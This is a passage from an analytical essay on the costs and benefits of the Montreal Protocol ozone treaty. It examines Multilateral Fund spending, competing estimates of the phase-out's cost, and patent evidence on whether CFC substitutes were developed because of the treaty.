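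The average is therefore about $11,600 a tonne. This probably overstates the cost of reducing consumption, because the spending total appears to include payments for closing factories that made the chemicals, while the tonnage excludes the production those closures ended.

Grover tested whether each additional tonne became more expensive to eliminate as countries got closer to zero consumption. He could not observe this marginal cost directly, so he used each project's average cost per tonne. For 2,911 projects, he compared this cost with the share of peak consumption that the country had already eliminated, allowing for fixed differences between countries. Each extra percentage point eliminated was associated with a cost about $390 a tonne higher. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he also allowed for differences between years, and he considered it weak evidence.

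A second test gave a clearer result. Grover identified 148 ways of replacing one of the chemicals, such as using cyclopentane instead of CFC-11, and ranked them by the date a project first used each one. Costs fell across the early methods and rose across the later ones, with the turning point somewhere around the 45th method, according to his coefficients. Each time a later project repeated a method, its cost was about $27 a tonne lower on average, which suggests that engineers learned from practice. These results held when he allowed for differences between years.

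His explanation is that the first methods already existed in other industries and only needed adapting. Once those ran out, companies with unusual equipment or processes had to develop something new. An earlier study by Stephen DeCanio and Catherine Norman had found only the decline, of about $570 per tonne each year, but its data stopped in 2003.

Part of the later rise may come from the unit of measurement. Grover counts tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting power, and many of the most expensive late methods in his data replace HCFCs, which have very low weights (0.055 for HCFC-22). A company that spends $10 to avoid a kilogram of HCFC-22 therefore appears to spend about $180 per weighted kilogram, even if the work is no harder than replacing CFC-12. His models do not adjust for the type of chemical, and they explain only about a sixth of the variation in cost.

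The data also show what the Fund agreed to pay, which sometimes differed from what a conversion cost. They leave out, for example, loss-making factories that closed without a grant. The early decline is still informative, since DeCanio and Norman found it before HCFC projects became common. A planner who assumed in 1991 that each further tonne would cost more than the last would have been wrong for most of the next decade.

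### The replenishments of 2023 and 2026

Grover reports that the donors provided around $400 million in each three-year period up to 2012. By 2023, their pledges since 1991 totaled roughly $4.7 billion, unadjusted for inflation.

For 2024–26, the parties agreed on a much larger budget of $965 million, according to the meeting summary reproduced in Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024). It was the largest replenishment in the Fund's history. IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* attributes much of the planned spending to climate goals, since the Fund now also pays for HFC reductions.

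The experts estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–29, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali. The parties settled on $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimated need. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The new contributions are smaller than in a typical period before 2012, even before adjusting for inflation.

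The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as adequate. The large sum left unspent partly supports this, because it suggests that the Fund had been approving projects more slowly than planned and could not quickly have used a much bigger budget. But it does not show that the experts overestimated the need, since delaying projects moves their cost into 2030–32, for which the experts already expect a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Donors' finances were also a concern during the talks, so the final figure probably reflects what donors were willing to pay as much as what the work required.

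### Disputes over the money

Donors and recipients have argued about which costs count as incremental since before the Fund existed. In Geneva in 1990, they had not settled whether to cover users' higher running costs, or exactly when a substitute became "available" to a developing country. One delegation accepted incremental cost as a measure of a country's burden but thought it a poor guide for funding individual projects, because a government might want to use money from one industry to pay for changes in another.

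Some critics think the Fund pays too little. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* states that the Fund's cost per kilogram does not measure the full cost to developing countries. It also describes concern that small and medium-sized firms could become the main remaining users of ozone-depleting substances. A workshop that uses half a tonne of CFC a year may need many of the same tools as a larger one, so its cost per kilogram is higher. Supporters of limits on cost per kilogram argue that they get more ozone protection from a fixed budget. This is true in the early years, but small firms must convert eventually if consumption is to reach zero.

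Other critics object that the Fund pays companies for changes they would have made anyway. EPA estimated in 1990 that an aerosol plant switching from CFCs to hydrocarbons would spend $50,000 to $750,000 and then save $85,000 to $1 million a year, because hydrocarbons were cheaper. Many such plants could have recovered the investment quickly without a grant. Critics later raised a similar objection to carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, an unwanted by-product.

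The Fund deducts expected savings from the grant. This limits overpayment, but it requires an estimate of what each company would have done without the treaty, and companies have an incentive to understate their plans. It can also leave a profitable conversion with little or no grant, which is sensible if the company can borrow the money and knows how to use flammable gases safely. Many firms in poorer countries could not borrow and lacked that knowledge, so they could be unable to make even an investment that would pay for itself in two years. The Fund helped pay for 86.5% of the reductions, but it may not have caused all of them, because there is no good estimate of how much of its spending went on changes that would have happened anyway.

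Late and missing contributions were a more practical problem. In UNEP's draft table of shares from May 1990, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus together owed 13% of the first budget. The Soviet Union collapsed the following year, and its successor states paid little for a long time. Article 10 requires industrial countries to finance the Fund but sets no penalty for failing to pay.

Supporters of the Fund can reply that arrears did not threaten its solvency. Under UNEP's draft rules, the Fund could not commit money it had not yet received, so a missing contribution meant fewer or later projects instead of a deficit. That protected the other donors, but companies had to wait longer for grants while their countries' deadlines stayed the same.

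## What did the phase-out cost, and had the cost been overestimated?

Supporters of the Protocol often say that the phase-out cost far less than officials and industry had predicted. In *Avantages et coûts mondiaux du Protocole de Montréal*, a study for the Canadian government, Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997) concluded that the overall cost was well below the first forecasts. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian research group, claims more generally that cost estimates for environmental regulation are often at least double the actual cost, and sometimes ten times or more.

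Cost forecasts from 1986 were much too high for two of the main CFCs, but forecasts from 1988 were apparently too low. No one has a full record of what the phase-out cost, and the large totals both sides quote are themselves mostly forecasts.

### Why the actual cost is hard to establish

EPA's 1988 cost totals were for a treaty that would halve CFC use by 1998. Governments replaced that target with a complete phase-out before the 50% ceiling applied, and they added controls on other solvents, HCFCs and methyl bromide. If the final cost was higher than EPA's figure, it could be because EPA misjudged the cost of each step or because governments took many more steps.

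Market prices are the best-documented evidence, but they show the marginal abatement cost, not the total. When a limit makes a CFC scarce, its price rises until switching costs the last user to give it up about as much as continuing to buy it. In the earlier example of a limit on CFC supply, the price rose by $5 a kilogram, and doing without 20 kilograms had a social cost of $60. From the price alone, an auditor could work out that the last kilogram cost about $5 to avoid and that all 20 cost at most $100, but no market record would show the actual total of $60.

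Taxes make the price harder to interpret. The United States has taxed CFCs since 1990, at $5.35 a pound in 1995 and $5.80 in 1996, as Lieberman notes in *Doomsday Déjà Vu* (1998), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI). A garage deciding whether to switch refrigerants looks at the full price, so leaving out the tax understates the marginal cost. But the tax is a transfer to the government, so counting all of it as a cost to society overstates the total. Permits have a similar effect, because the price includes their value, which goes to whoever holds them. Lieberman also describes a large black market in CFCs smuggled from Russia, China and India, which made CFCs cheaper than they would have been under the legal limits alone.

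The baseline causes a different problem, because no one can observe what firms would have spent without the treaty. The further an estimate extends into the future, the more it depends on an assumption about how much CFC the world would have used.

### Hammitt's test of the forecasts

James Hammitt, who had worked on CFCs at RAND, avoided some of these problems by testing marginal costs instead of totals. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared published forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFC use in the United States with estimates based on the prices buyers later paid. One set of forecasts dates from May 1986, 16 months before governments signed the Protocol, and the other from August 1988, 11 months after. The dates match RAND's updated cost study and EPA's regulatory impact analysis.

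The 1986 cost forecasts were substantially too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but modestly too low for CFC-113, the solvent that electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. The 1988 forecasts appear to have been too low for CFCs generally.

The result for CFC-113 is surprising because electronics is the standard example of an industry that found the change cheap or even profitable. The explanation may lie in the difference between average and marginal cost. Smith and colleagues estimated that a quarter of CFC-113 users in industrial countries saved $1.50 for each kilogram they replaced, a quarter broke even, and the remaining half paid $3.00. The average is therefore:

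0.25 × (−$1.50) + 0.25 × $0 + 0.50 × $3.00 = $1.13 a kilogram

Users who save money by switching do so first and then have little effect on the price. The price depends on the users who find switching expensive, so it can indicate a cost of $3.00 when the average is only $1.13. A forecast of the marginal cost could therefore have been too low even though the overall cost to the industry was small.

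Hammitt's finding about 1988 also fits what EPA published that year. In its fast-adoption case, which produced the familiar $21 billion total, EPA projected no rise in CFC prices in 1989, so that forecast could be too high only if prices fell. EPA also assumed that firms would take the cheapest of its many listed measures first. Listing more measures lowers the forecast, and a list of technical options easily leaves out the difficulty and delay of adopting them.

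Hammitt's study covers one country and only the years for which there are both forecasts and prices. It cannot show whether EPA's totals were too high, because a forecast can misjudge the cost of eliminating the last kilogram and still get the total cost right. But it does show that not every early estimate was too high.

### A falling cost per kilogram

Another common argument is that EPA's own estimate of the cost per kilogram fell between 1988 and 1993, even though the target had changed from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. The usual source is a 1996 World Resources Institute book, edited by Elizabeth Cook. The institute is an environmental research group in Washington, and its book is a secondary source. EPA's own analyses from those years date from 1988 and 1992, with an addendum in 1993.

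Those analyses are all forecasts. The falling estimates show that EPA became more optimistic, which is a reasonable response to good news from industry, but they do not show that firms spent less than EPA had expected. If Hammitt is right about the marginal cost, the first estimate was already too optimistic in one respect.

The average cost per kilogram can also fall without any chemical becoming cheaper to replace. Smith and colleagues put the cost of replacing CFC refrigerants in industrial countries at $4.62 a kilogram and the cost of replacing methyl chloroform, a solvent the parties added in 1990, at $1.50. Replacing 100 kilograms of the refrigerant would cost $462. Replacing 100 kilograms of methyl chloroform as well would lower the average from $4.62 to $3.06 but raise the total to $612.

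EPA's estimates of the total cost did rise. In 1988 the agency expected the Protocol to cost the United States between $21 billion and $40 billion through 2075. By 1992–93 its scenarios for the phase-out ranged from about $40 billion to $60 billion, according to Lieberman. Some of the increase is due to inflation, and the later scenarios cover deeper cuts and more chemicals. Supporters of the treaty can therefore cite the falling unit cost in EPA's analyses, while critics can cite the rising total in the same analyses.

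### How accurate are cost estimates for other rules?

Wider research on American regulation gives some support to the idea that agencies overestimate costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared estimates made before and after 25 environmental and workplace safety rules took effect. The earlier estimate of total cost was too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6.

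Much of this error came from overestimating how much pollution the rules would cut, rather than the cost of cutting each unit. Suppose an agency expects a rule to eliminate 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne, and the rule eliminates only 60 tonnes at that price. The cost is $60,000 instead of $100,000, but the public also gets 40% less pollution control than the agency expected. Harrington and colleagues note that estimates of the benefits of such rules may therefore have been too high as well. For EPA and workplace safety rules, they found that estimates of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. The exception was rules that relied on economic incentives such as tradable permits, for which estimates of unit cost were consistently too high.

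The American CFC controls combined permits with a tax, so they belong with the exceptions. Hammitt's result for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 fits the pattern, but his result for 1988 does not. The error in quantity was also the opposite of the usual one, because governments cut far more than the 1988 analysis assumed.

A later review for the research institute Resources for the Future is more cautious. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. They agree that earlier reviews found more overestimates than underestimates, but call that conclusion "largely suggestive". The earlier reviews covered small and overlapping sets of rules, and some measured only part of the cost or used price changes as a stand-in for it. Of the 28 newer studies, only a few provide evidence about a rule's total cost.

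Fraas and colleagues found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way from the one EPA had expected. Other errors came from engineering models, wrong baselines and technologies that analysts had not foreseen. Some of the possible causes they list push estimates up, and others push them down:

- An agency may choose high cost figures to protect a rule in court, or low ones to make it look better.
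- Analysts may put little effort into refining costs when the benefits are obviously much larger, as they were in EPA's ozone analysis.
- Companies will object loudly if an agency underestimates their costs, but have less reason to correct an overestimate.
- Analysts often leave out the short-term costs of adjustment, which makes the estimate too low.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), an EPA working paper, points out that cost estimates are not necessarily biased even if most of them were too high or the average ratio of estimated to actual cost is above one. For example, if an agency estimates that two rules will cost $100 million each, and one costs $50 million and the other $150 million, its estimates are right on average. But the ratios of estimated to actual cost are 2.0 and 0.67, and their average of 1.33 makes it look as if the agency overestimated costs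 by a third.

The economist Frank Ackerman, reviewing this research, notes that the White House budget office has claimed that agencies underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them. The evidence does not support a standard correction in either direction, and especially not halving every forecast.

### The critics' bill for American consumers

The highest published totals for the United States come from opponents of the phase-out. In 1994 the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* estimated the cost for refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over the following decade. Lieberman, who wrote that study, repeated the range in 1998 as $45–100 billion and called the phase-out one of the most expensive environmental measures to date.

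| Item | Low ($ billion) | High ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle air conditioners | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Extra energy use | 0 | 32.1 |
| Household refrigerators | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| HCFCs and equipment that uses them | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Refrigeration in shops and other businesses | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Cooling units for large buildings (chillers) | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Total | 44.5 | 99.4 |

Cars are the largest item. Lieberman counts more than 100 million American owners of cars with CFC air conditioning, so $28–42 billion comes to at most $280–420 each. That is plausible, because the retail price of CFC-12 had reached $40 to $50 a pound in the United States by 1998. Putting three pounds into a leaking system would have cost the owner about $135 for the refrigerant alone. Two such repairs would have cost about $270, close to the low estimate of $280.

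CEI's total is less convincing as a cost to society. CFC-12 sold for about 70 cents a pound in 1987, though that was not a retail price, and the chemical had not become 60 times harder to make. Most of what motorists paid for scarce refrigerant went to people who held stocks of it, to dealers and to the government. EPA would have called these payments transfers and left them out of its headline figure. The social cost consists of the new parts, the labour of converting or repairing air conditioners, and the lost comfort of drivers who decided to do without. To the extent that CEI's total includes higher refrigerant prices, it measures something different from EPA's. That is still a fair thing to measure, because a person who pays $135 bears that expense whoever receives the money.

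American policy was also partly responsible for the high price of CFC-12 in the United States. In most of western Europe, which was under the same phase-out, it still cost well below $10 a pound. The American tax explains less than a fifth of the difference, and Lieberman attributes much of the rest to strict US enforcement against smugglers. Europe's low price is not a good measure of the cost of compliance either, because illegal imports helped keep it down.

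CEI's second main argument is that owners had to replace equipment early. Lieberman blames the faster schedule agreed in 1992, which affected about $132 billion worth of existing equipment that used CFCs. Early replacement is a real cost, and EPA's 1988 analysis of a gradual 50% cut could not have included it, but it is much smaller than the value of the equipment. At a 5% discount rate, buying a $100,000 chiller five years sooner than planned costs the owner about $22,000. The cost is somewhat higher because later replacements also come sooner, and somewhat lower if the new machine is more efficient.

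The energy item is the weakest. It ranges from zero to $32.1 billion, which makes up more than half of the $55 billion gap between the low and high totals. CEI thought new equipment might be less efficient than CFC systems, which had been fine-tuned for decades. That was a reasonable worry in 1994. But Lieberman repeated the range four years later as evidence of what the phase-out had cost, although it was a forecast made before production stopped.

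He also set his total beside several others. The table adds EPA's 1988 estimate for comparison.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | US, 50% CFC cut and halon freeze, to 2075 | 21–40 |
| EPA, 1992–93 | US, complete phase-out | 40–60 |
| CEI, 1994 | US, refrigeration and air conditioning only, ten years | 45–99 |
| DuPont, 1996 | Industrial countries, CFC phase-out | about 40 |
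| Smith and colleagues, 1997 | World, all controlled chemicals, to 2060 | 235 |

The bottom of CEI's range overlaps EPA's, but CEI's figure covers only ten years and one group of uses. Smith and colleagues estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning would cost all industrial countries $47.7 billion through 2060. CEI's low figure for the United States alone is nearly as high. Different treatment of refrigerant prices could explain much of the gap.

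Some defenders of the treaty, by contrast, understated its costs. In Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997), a brochure on the Canadian study, Stephen Andersen, who co-chaired the Protocol's technology and economics panel, wrote that most consumers had not noticed any effect on prices. This may have been true of people who bought spray cans or computers, but American motorists with a leaking air conditioner would have noticed higher prices.

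### How the Canadian study reached $235 billion

The most widely quoted global figures come from Smith and colleagues at the consulting firm ARC, in a study Environment Canada commissioned for the treaty's tenth anniversary. They estimated a cost of $235 billion, 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths, and $459 billion in benefits to fishing, farming and materials. The dollar values are in 1997 US dollars, discounted at 5% a year.

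The consultants estimated the cost of replacing each chemical in each use by multiplying an average cost per kilogram by the number of kilograms the treaty would avoid each year. Like EPA, they left out transfers.

| Chemical and use | Cost per kg, industrial countries | Total cost worldwide ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning | $4.62 | 95.4 |
| Methyl chloroform | $1.50 | 47.8 |
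| HCFCs | $2.89 | 33.1 |
| CFCs in solvents | $1.13 | 18.7 |
| CFCs in foams | $1.48 | 17.9 |
| Halons | −$1.50 to $30.00 | 12.6 |
| Methyl bromide | $4.40 | 7.8 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | $0.92 | 5.7 |
| CFCs in sterilising gas | $1.43 | 1.3 |
| CFCs in aerosols | −$0.88 | −5.3 |

Industrial countries bear $162.3 billion of the total and Article 5 countries $72.7 billion. The figure for aerosols is negative because hydrocarbon propellants cost up to 80% less than CFCs, and this saving outweighed the $2.5 billion cost of developing new asthma inhalers.

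The $235 billion often cited as the cost of the phase-out is largely a forecast, which the consultants published in 1997 and which covers the years to 2060. They assumed the average cost per kilogram would stay the same for the next six decades. For some chemicals, they also relied on earlier forecasts. The figure for methyl chloroform, the second-largest item, draws on EPA's 1992 analysis, so a comparison with EPA's estimates would partly compare the agency's work with itself.

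The total also depends on very high growth in the baseline. The consultants assumed that, without the treaty, use of CFC-113 would have grown by 5% a year until 2010 and 2% a year until 2060. Use would then rise from 176,200 tonnes in 1986 to about 1.5 million tonnes, more than the world's use of all CFCs together in 1986. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that growth could be slower and that they did not allow for other measures countries might have taken. Slower growth would lower both the cost and the benefits.

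If hydrocarbons were so much cheaper than CFCs, many aerosol makers would probably have switched eventually without a treaty. Their savings would then not count as a benefit of the treaty.

For the largest item, refrigeration in Article 5 countries, the consultants derive a cost of $8.15 a kilogram, but their summary table gives $6.64. Correcting this would raise or lower the global total of $235 billion by around $10 billion, depending on which figure they used. The difference is only about 4%, but it is a reason not to quote the total to the nearest billion.

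### The $459 billion depends on fish

For benefits other than health, the consultants had no worldwide data. They took EPA's 1992 estimates for the United States and divided them by the American share of world production:

| | US benefit ($ billion) | US share of world output | World benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | 14.3 | 6% | 238 |
| Agriculture | 34.4 | 18% | 191 |
| Building plastics | 7.5 | 25% | 30 |
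| Total | 56.2 | – | 459 |

This method assumes that a tonne of fish caught anywhere is as sensitive to ultraviolet radiation, and as valuable, as a tonne caught by Americans. Because Americans catch only a small share of the world's fish, the method also multiplies any error in EPA's figure by nearly 17. Smith and colleagues warn that the figure was already doubtful, because newer research on plankton pointed to much smaller effects than EPA had assumed. They advise treating the fisheries benefit as a maximum.

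Without fisheries, the remaining benefits come to $221 billion, slightly less than the $235 billion cost. Estimates of all benefits other than health range from $230 billion to $918 billion, so the low end is also just below the cost. The claim that the treaty pays for itself even without counting health benefits is therefore much less secure than it appears in the brochure.

The response to the discount rate is another warning sign:

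| Discount rate | Benefits other than health ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 570 | 394 | 176 |
| 5% | 459 | 235 | 224 |
| 7% | 406 | 126 | 280 |

A higher discount rate should reduce the benefits more than the costs, as it did in EPA's 1988 analysis. In these figures it reduces the costs more, so the treaty looks better when the future is given less weight. The consultants write that the net benefit increases with a lower discount rate and a longer period, but their tables show it falling in both cases. They may have made a mistake when they adapted EPA's figures, which used a 2% rate and ran to 2075. Whatever the cause, the $459 billion figure is too unreliable to support a precise benefit-cost ratio.

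### Who put a price on health?

Smith and colleagues chose not to put a money value on the health effects. After reviewing the values used in national studies, they and their international advisory committee agreed that no method could be applied worldwide to everything from cataracts to deaths. They instead reported the health effects as numbers of cases and wrote the total as "$224 billion plus the health benefits". The brochure explains more bluntly that there is no universally accepted value for a human life.

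Later publicity from the UN Environment Programme credits the treaty with about $1.8 trillion in health benefits worldwide and almost $460 billion in avoided damage to farming, fishing and materials. The second figure comes from the Canadian study, but the first cannot, because that study deliberately put no monetary value on health benefits. Anyone who adds the two is therefore combining the study's estimate with a health valuation from elsewhere.

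The choice of method makes a large difference. At the $3 million per death that EPA used in 1988, the 333,500 deaths come to $1.0 trillion. If the deaths would have occurred on average 50 years after 1997, the study's 5% discount rate reduces that to about $87 billion. Cataracts and non-fatal cancers would add to either figure.

### Why the world total is smaller than the American one

EPA estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would prevent 3.65 million skin cancer deaths in the United States. The Canadian study's estimate for the entire world, nine years later, was less than a tenth of that. Most of the difference comes from what each study counted rather than from a finding that the danger was much smaller.

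| | EPA, 1988 | Smith and colleagues, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Americans born before 2075 | World |
| Last year in which deaths count | 2165 | 2060 |
| Skin cancer cases avoided | about 174 million | 20.6 million |
| Share of non-melanoma cancers that are fatal | 3.75% (squamous cell only) | 0.1–1.0% |
| Deaths avoided | 3.65 million | 171,000–496,000 |

The end date matters most. EPA expected 76% of the deaths to be among people born between 2030 and 2075, who would be no older than 30 in 2060. Almost none of those deaths would fall within the Canadian study's period, which ends that year. Removing them leaves fewer than 900,000, and many of those would also come after 2060, because most of the people in the remaining group would still be under 75 then. Skin cancer takes decades to develop, and the worst ozone loss in the baseline comes late. Moving the Canadian model's end date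 from 2060 to 2070 raises its midpoint from 333,500 deaths to about 498,000.

The assumed death rates explain a smaller part of the difference. The Canadian estimate of 333,500 deaths is the midpoint of a range, and it implies that 0.55% of non-melanoma cancers and 15% of melanomas are fatal. About 40% of the 19.1 million non-melanoma cases are squamous cell carcinomas. If 3.75% of those were fatal, as EPA assumed, they alone would cause about 287,000 deaths, compared with 105,000 for all non-melanoma cancers in the Canadian midpoint. That would raise the total to about 515,000.

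The Canadian study also estimated the effect of governments acting later instead of never, a question EPA left open in 1988. The consultants projected that a 20-year delay would have led to 70,000 to 198,000 more deaths by 2060. The midpoint, 134,000, is 40% of the deaths avoided in the main comparison. If governments would have controlled CFCs by 2007 anyway, the 1987 treaty deserves credit for roughly that share. Only part of the $235 billion cost would then be due to the treaty, though the consultants did not calculate how much.

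### How far the overestimation claim holds

The claim that costs were overestimated is sound for CFC-11 and CFC-12 if it refers to the May 1986 forecast, which put the marginal cost of controlling them substantially too high. The error mattered because these were the most widely used CFCs, and anyone who waited in 1986 for controls on them to look affordable was relying on those figures.

The claim that costs were overestimated does not hold for EPA's 1988 analysis. Evidence from prices suggests that the agency underestimated the marginal cost, and no one has calculated the actual total cost of the original 50% cut, because that policy was never completed. Industry's record is also mixed. In December 1987 Kevin Fay of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy predicted that the rules would double the price of CFCs, and American motorists later paid far more than double. But he was predicting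 the effect of a much weaker policy, so the comparison does not show that he was wrong.

No good evidence supports the strongest claim of overestimation, that the phase-out cost half or a tenth of what people had expected. That claim is usually based on comparing one forecast with a later one, or on industries such as aerosols and electronics, where many firms saved money. Refrigeration and car air conditioning were more expensive to change, and refrigeration and air conditioning account for 40% of the total in the Canadian figures.

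## Did the substitutes come before the treaty or because of it?

By the mid-1990s, companies were selling refrigerants, foam-blowing agents and cleaning processes that no one could buy in 1987. If industry already had these substitutes when the treaty was negotiated, governments took little risk in signing it, and the ozone case offers little guidance on acting while costs are uncertain. If companies developed them because of the treaty, a firm target can itself lower the cost of compliance.

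Sunstein holds that the substitutes came first, writing that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". Benedick, the chief US negotiator, credited the treaty, writing that it pushed industry in directions it had thought impossible two years earlier. They disagree partly about what counts as a substitute. Chemists had known most of the replacement molecules for decades, but few were on the market.

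### Molecules without a market

A molecule of CFC-12 contains one carbon atom, two fluorine atoms and two chlorine atoms. Replacing one chlorine atom with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The hydrogen makes the molecule break down more easily in the lower atmosphere, so little or no chlorine reaches the ozone layer. HCFC-22 lasts about 12 years in the air, compared with about a century for CFC-12. A good substitute also had to behave much like the CFC it replaced, so chemists knew roughly which compounds to try. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) traces the first patents on such compounds to the 1930s.

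DuPont searched among these compounds in the 1970s. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's policy. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, but equipment designed for CFC-12 could not run on it without changes.

Research on substitutes largely stopped around 1981. In new reports, the National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further controls. DuPont withdrew its funding. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". DuPont had the chemists and a list of candidates but gave up when regulation began to look unlikely, which is good evidence against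 the idea that the market would have produced the substitutes anyway.

The White House background paper of May 1987, in the Reagan Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) folder, still estimated that commercial substitutes were five to ten years away. But none of the obstacles it listed required discovering a new molecule.

The case for the first view is strongest for the simpler measures. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) asked what governments could have achieved by acting in 1975, just after the first warnings. Aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and Willi and colleagues assume that the whole world could have eliminated 97% of that use, much as North America did by 1978. They also assume that servicing equipment better could have cut production by a quarter, and that HCFC-22 could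 have replaced 20% of refrigerant use from 1980.

Their case is strong for aerosols, because manufacturers did switch in the 1970s. Their assumption that all use of the solvent CFC-113 could have ended in 1975 is less convincing. As evidence that such changes were feasible, they cite announcements from 1988 to 1990, which show how fast industry could move once a treaty was in place or clearly coming. They also leave HFC-134a out of their scenario. Chemists had developed and tested this refrigerant in the 1970s, but no one produced it commercially until after the treaty.

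### DuPont changes its position

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the ozone science. They knew from industry data that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American aerosol market. Ozone loss was significant in almost every scenario they ran with growing CFC production. They concluded that production should not rise, and senior managers agreed. DuPont made its new position public in September, just after the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had announced its own.

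European producers suspected that a technical breakthrough had prompted the announcement. They eventually accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth.

DuPont was still some way from having a product. Industry said it could develop substitutes within about five years, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress up to that point as limited. It is hard to rule out a secret process from public statements alone, but one ought to have shown up in patent records.

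### Patents before and after 1987

To look for those traces, Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and collected every name chemists used for them (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names). She then searched the texts of 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one of the 14.

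The counts are low and nearly flat until 1987 and then climb steeply. Chemical research in general might have been growing, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that regulators class as hazardous air pollutants. They have many industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From this group she chose the 28 whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. Her estimate of the treaty's effect is a difference between two differences:

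effect = (substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (comparison chemicals after − comparison chemicals before)

One weakness of this method is that it counts a patent naming five substitutes five times, and about 40% of the patents name more than one. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate, counting each document once and comparing all 14 molecules as a group with a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed the same trend before the treaty.

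| | Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | Extra articles a year, 1988–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Each substitute separately | 21 per substitute (almost 400%) | 13 per substitute (576%) |
| All 14 together | 84 in total (135%) | 49 in total (177%) |

The lower figures are the safer ones to quote. Even they mean that patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua also tested the European suspicion and found that monthly patent applications rose gradually. If companies had already had finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors did once the treaty created a market, and applications would have spiked in late 1987 and early 1988. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, although these newcomers accounted for only 43% of the patents. DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, probably had a head start, since they filed some influential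 patents within weeks of the signing, but most of their patents date from after 1989.

The type of patent also changed. Patents on lubricants, for instance, became important only after 1987. A compressor needs oil that mixes with its refrigerant, and the mineral oils that worked with CFC-12 do not mix well with HFC-134a. The HFC-134a molecule was already known, but it took work of this kind to make a refrigerator that could run on it for 15 years.

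Consumer anger over the ozone hole may have driven some of the research, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because patents also rose sharply for nearly all of the six substitutes used only in industrial applications, such as large cooling units and precision cleaning.

The study is less able to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of expecting one. Research takes time to produce a patent, and the increase becomes statistically significant only in 1989. Some of the work behind it could have started in 1986, when DuPont changed its position and American officials were already preparing to negotiate. The estimate also includes the effects of the London and Copenhagen amendments and of national laws. In March 1988, scientists firmly linked the ozone hole to CFCs, which made stricter rules more likely regardless of what governments had signed in Montreal. The comparison chemicals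 cannot correct for the effect of this finding because it did not concern them.

The choice of molecules may exaggerate the effect too. Twelve of the 14 come from an industry-related report of December 1988, when companies had already picked their favourites. Patents on those molecules would rise even if researchers had just switched to them from other candidates.

Dugoua's results are therefore strong evidence that actual or expected regulation led to the development of substitutes, but weaker evidence that the 1987 text in particular did. They do not measure costs, and a firm can file many patents on a chemical that remains expensive.

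In an influential model from 1994, the economist Scott Barrett showed that many countries will join an environmental treaty only if cutting pollution is so cheap that they would do much of it alone. Dugoua uses her results to reply that one round of cuts can make the next one cheaper. Suppose a country gains $6 from each kilogram of CFC it eliminates. Eliminating the first half of its use costs $2 a kilogram and the second half $10, so the country will agree only to a 50% cut. If firms learn from making that cut how to eliminate the rest for $4 a kilogram, the country will agree to a phase-out a few years later. This fits the sequence from Montreal to London and Copenhagen, but Dugoua infers the fall in cost from the growth in research and the tighter targets that followed.

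### How a cap creates customers

At the 1987 price of CFC-12, a car maker had no reason to pay several times as much for HFC-134a and redesign its air conditioners as well. A cap changes this by making CFC-12 scarce and more expensive.

EPA estimated in 1988 that, if adoption was slow, HFC-134a would become worthwhile in cars once the price of CFC-12 had risen by $5.48 a kilogram, to about $7. It expected this to happen in 1998, when the 50% ceiling took effect. The price would then level off, because car makers would switch instead of paying more. Chemical companies could see from the treaty's schedule roughly when their customers would appear, which mattered because each substitute took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

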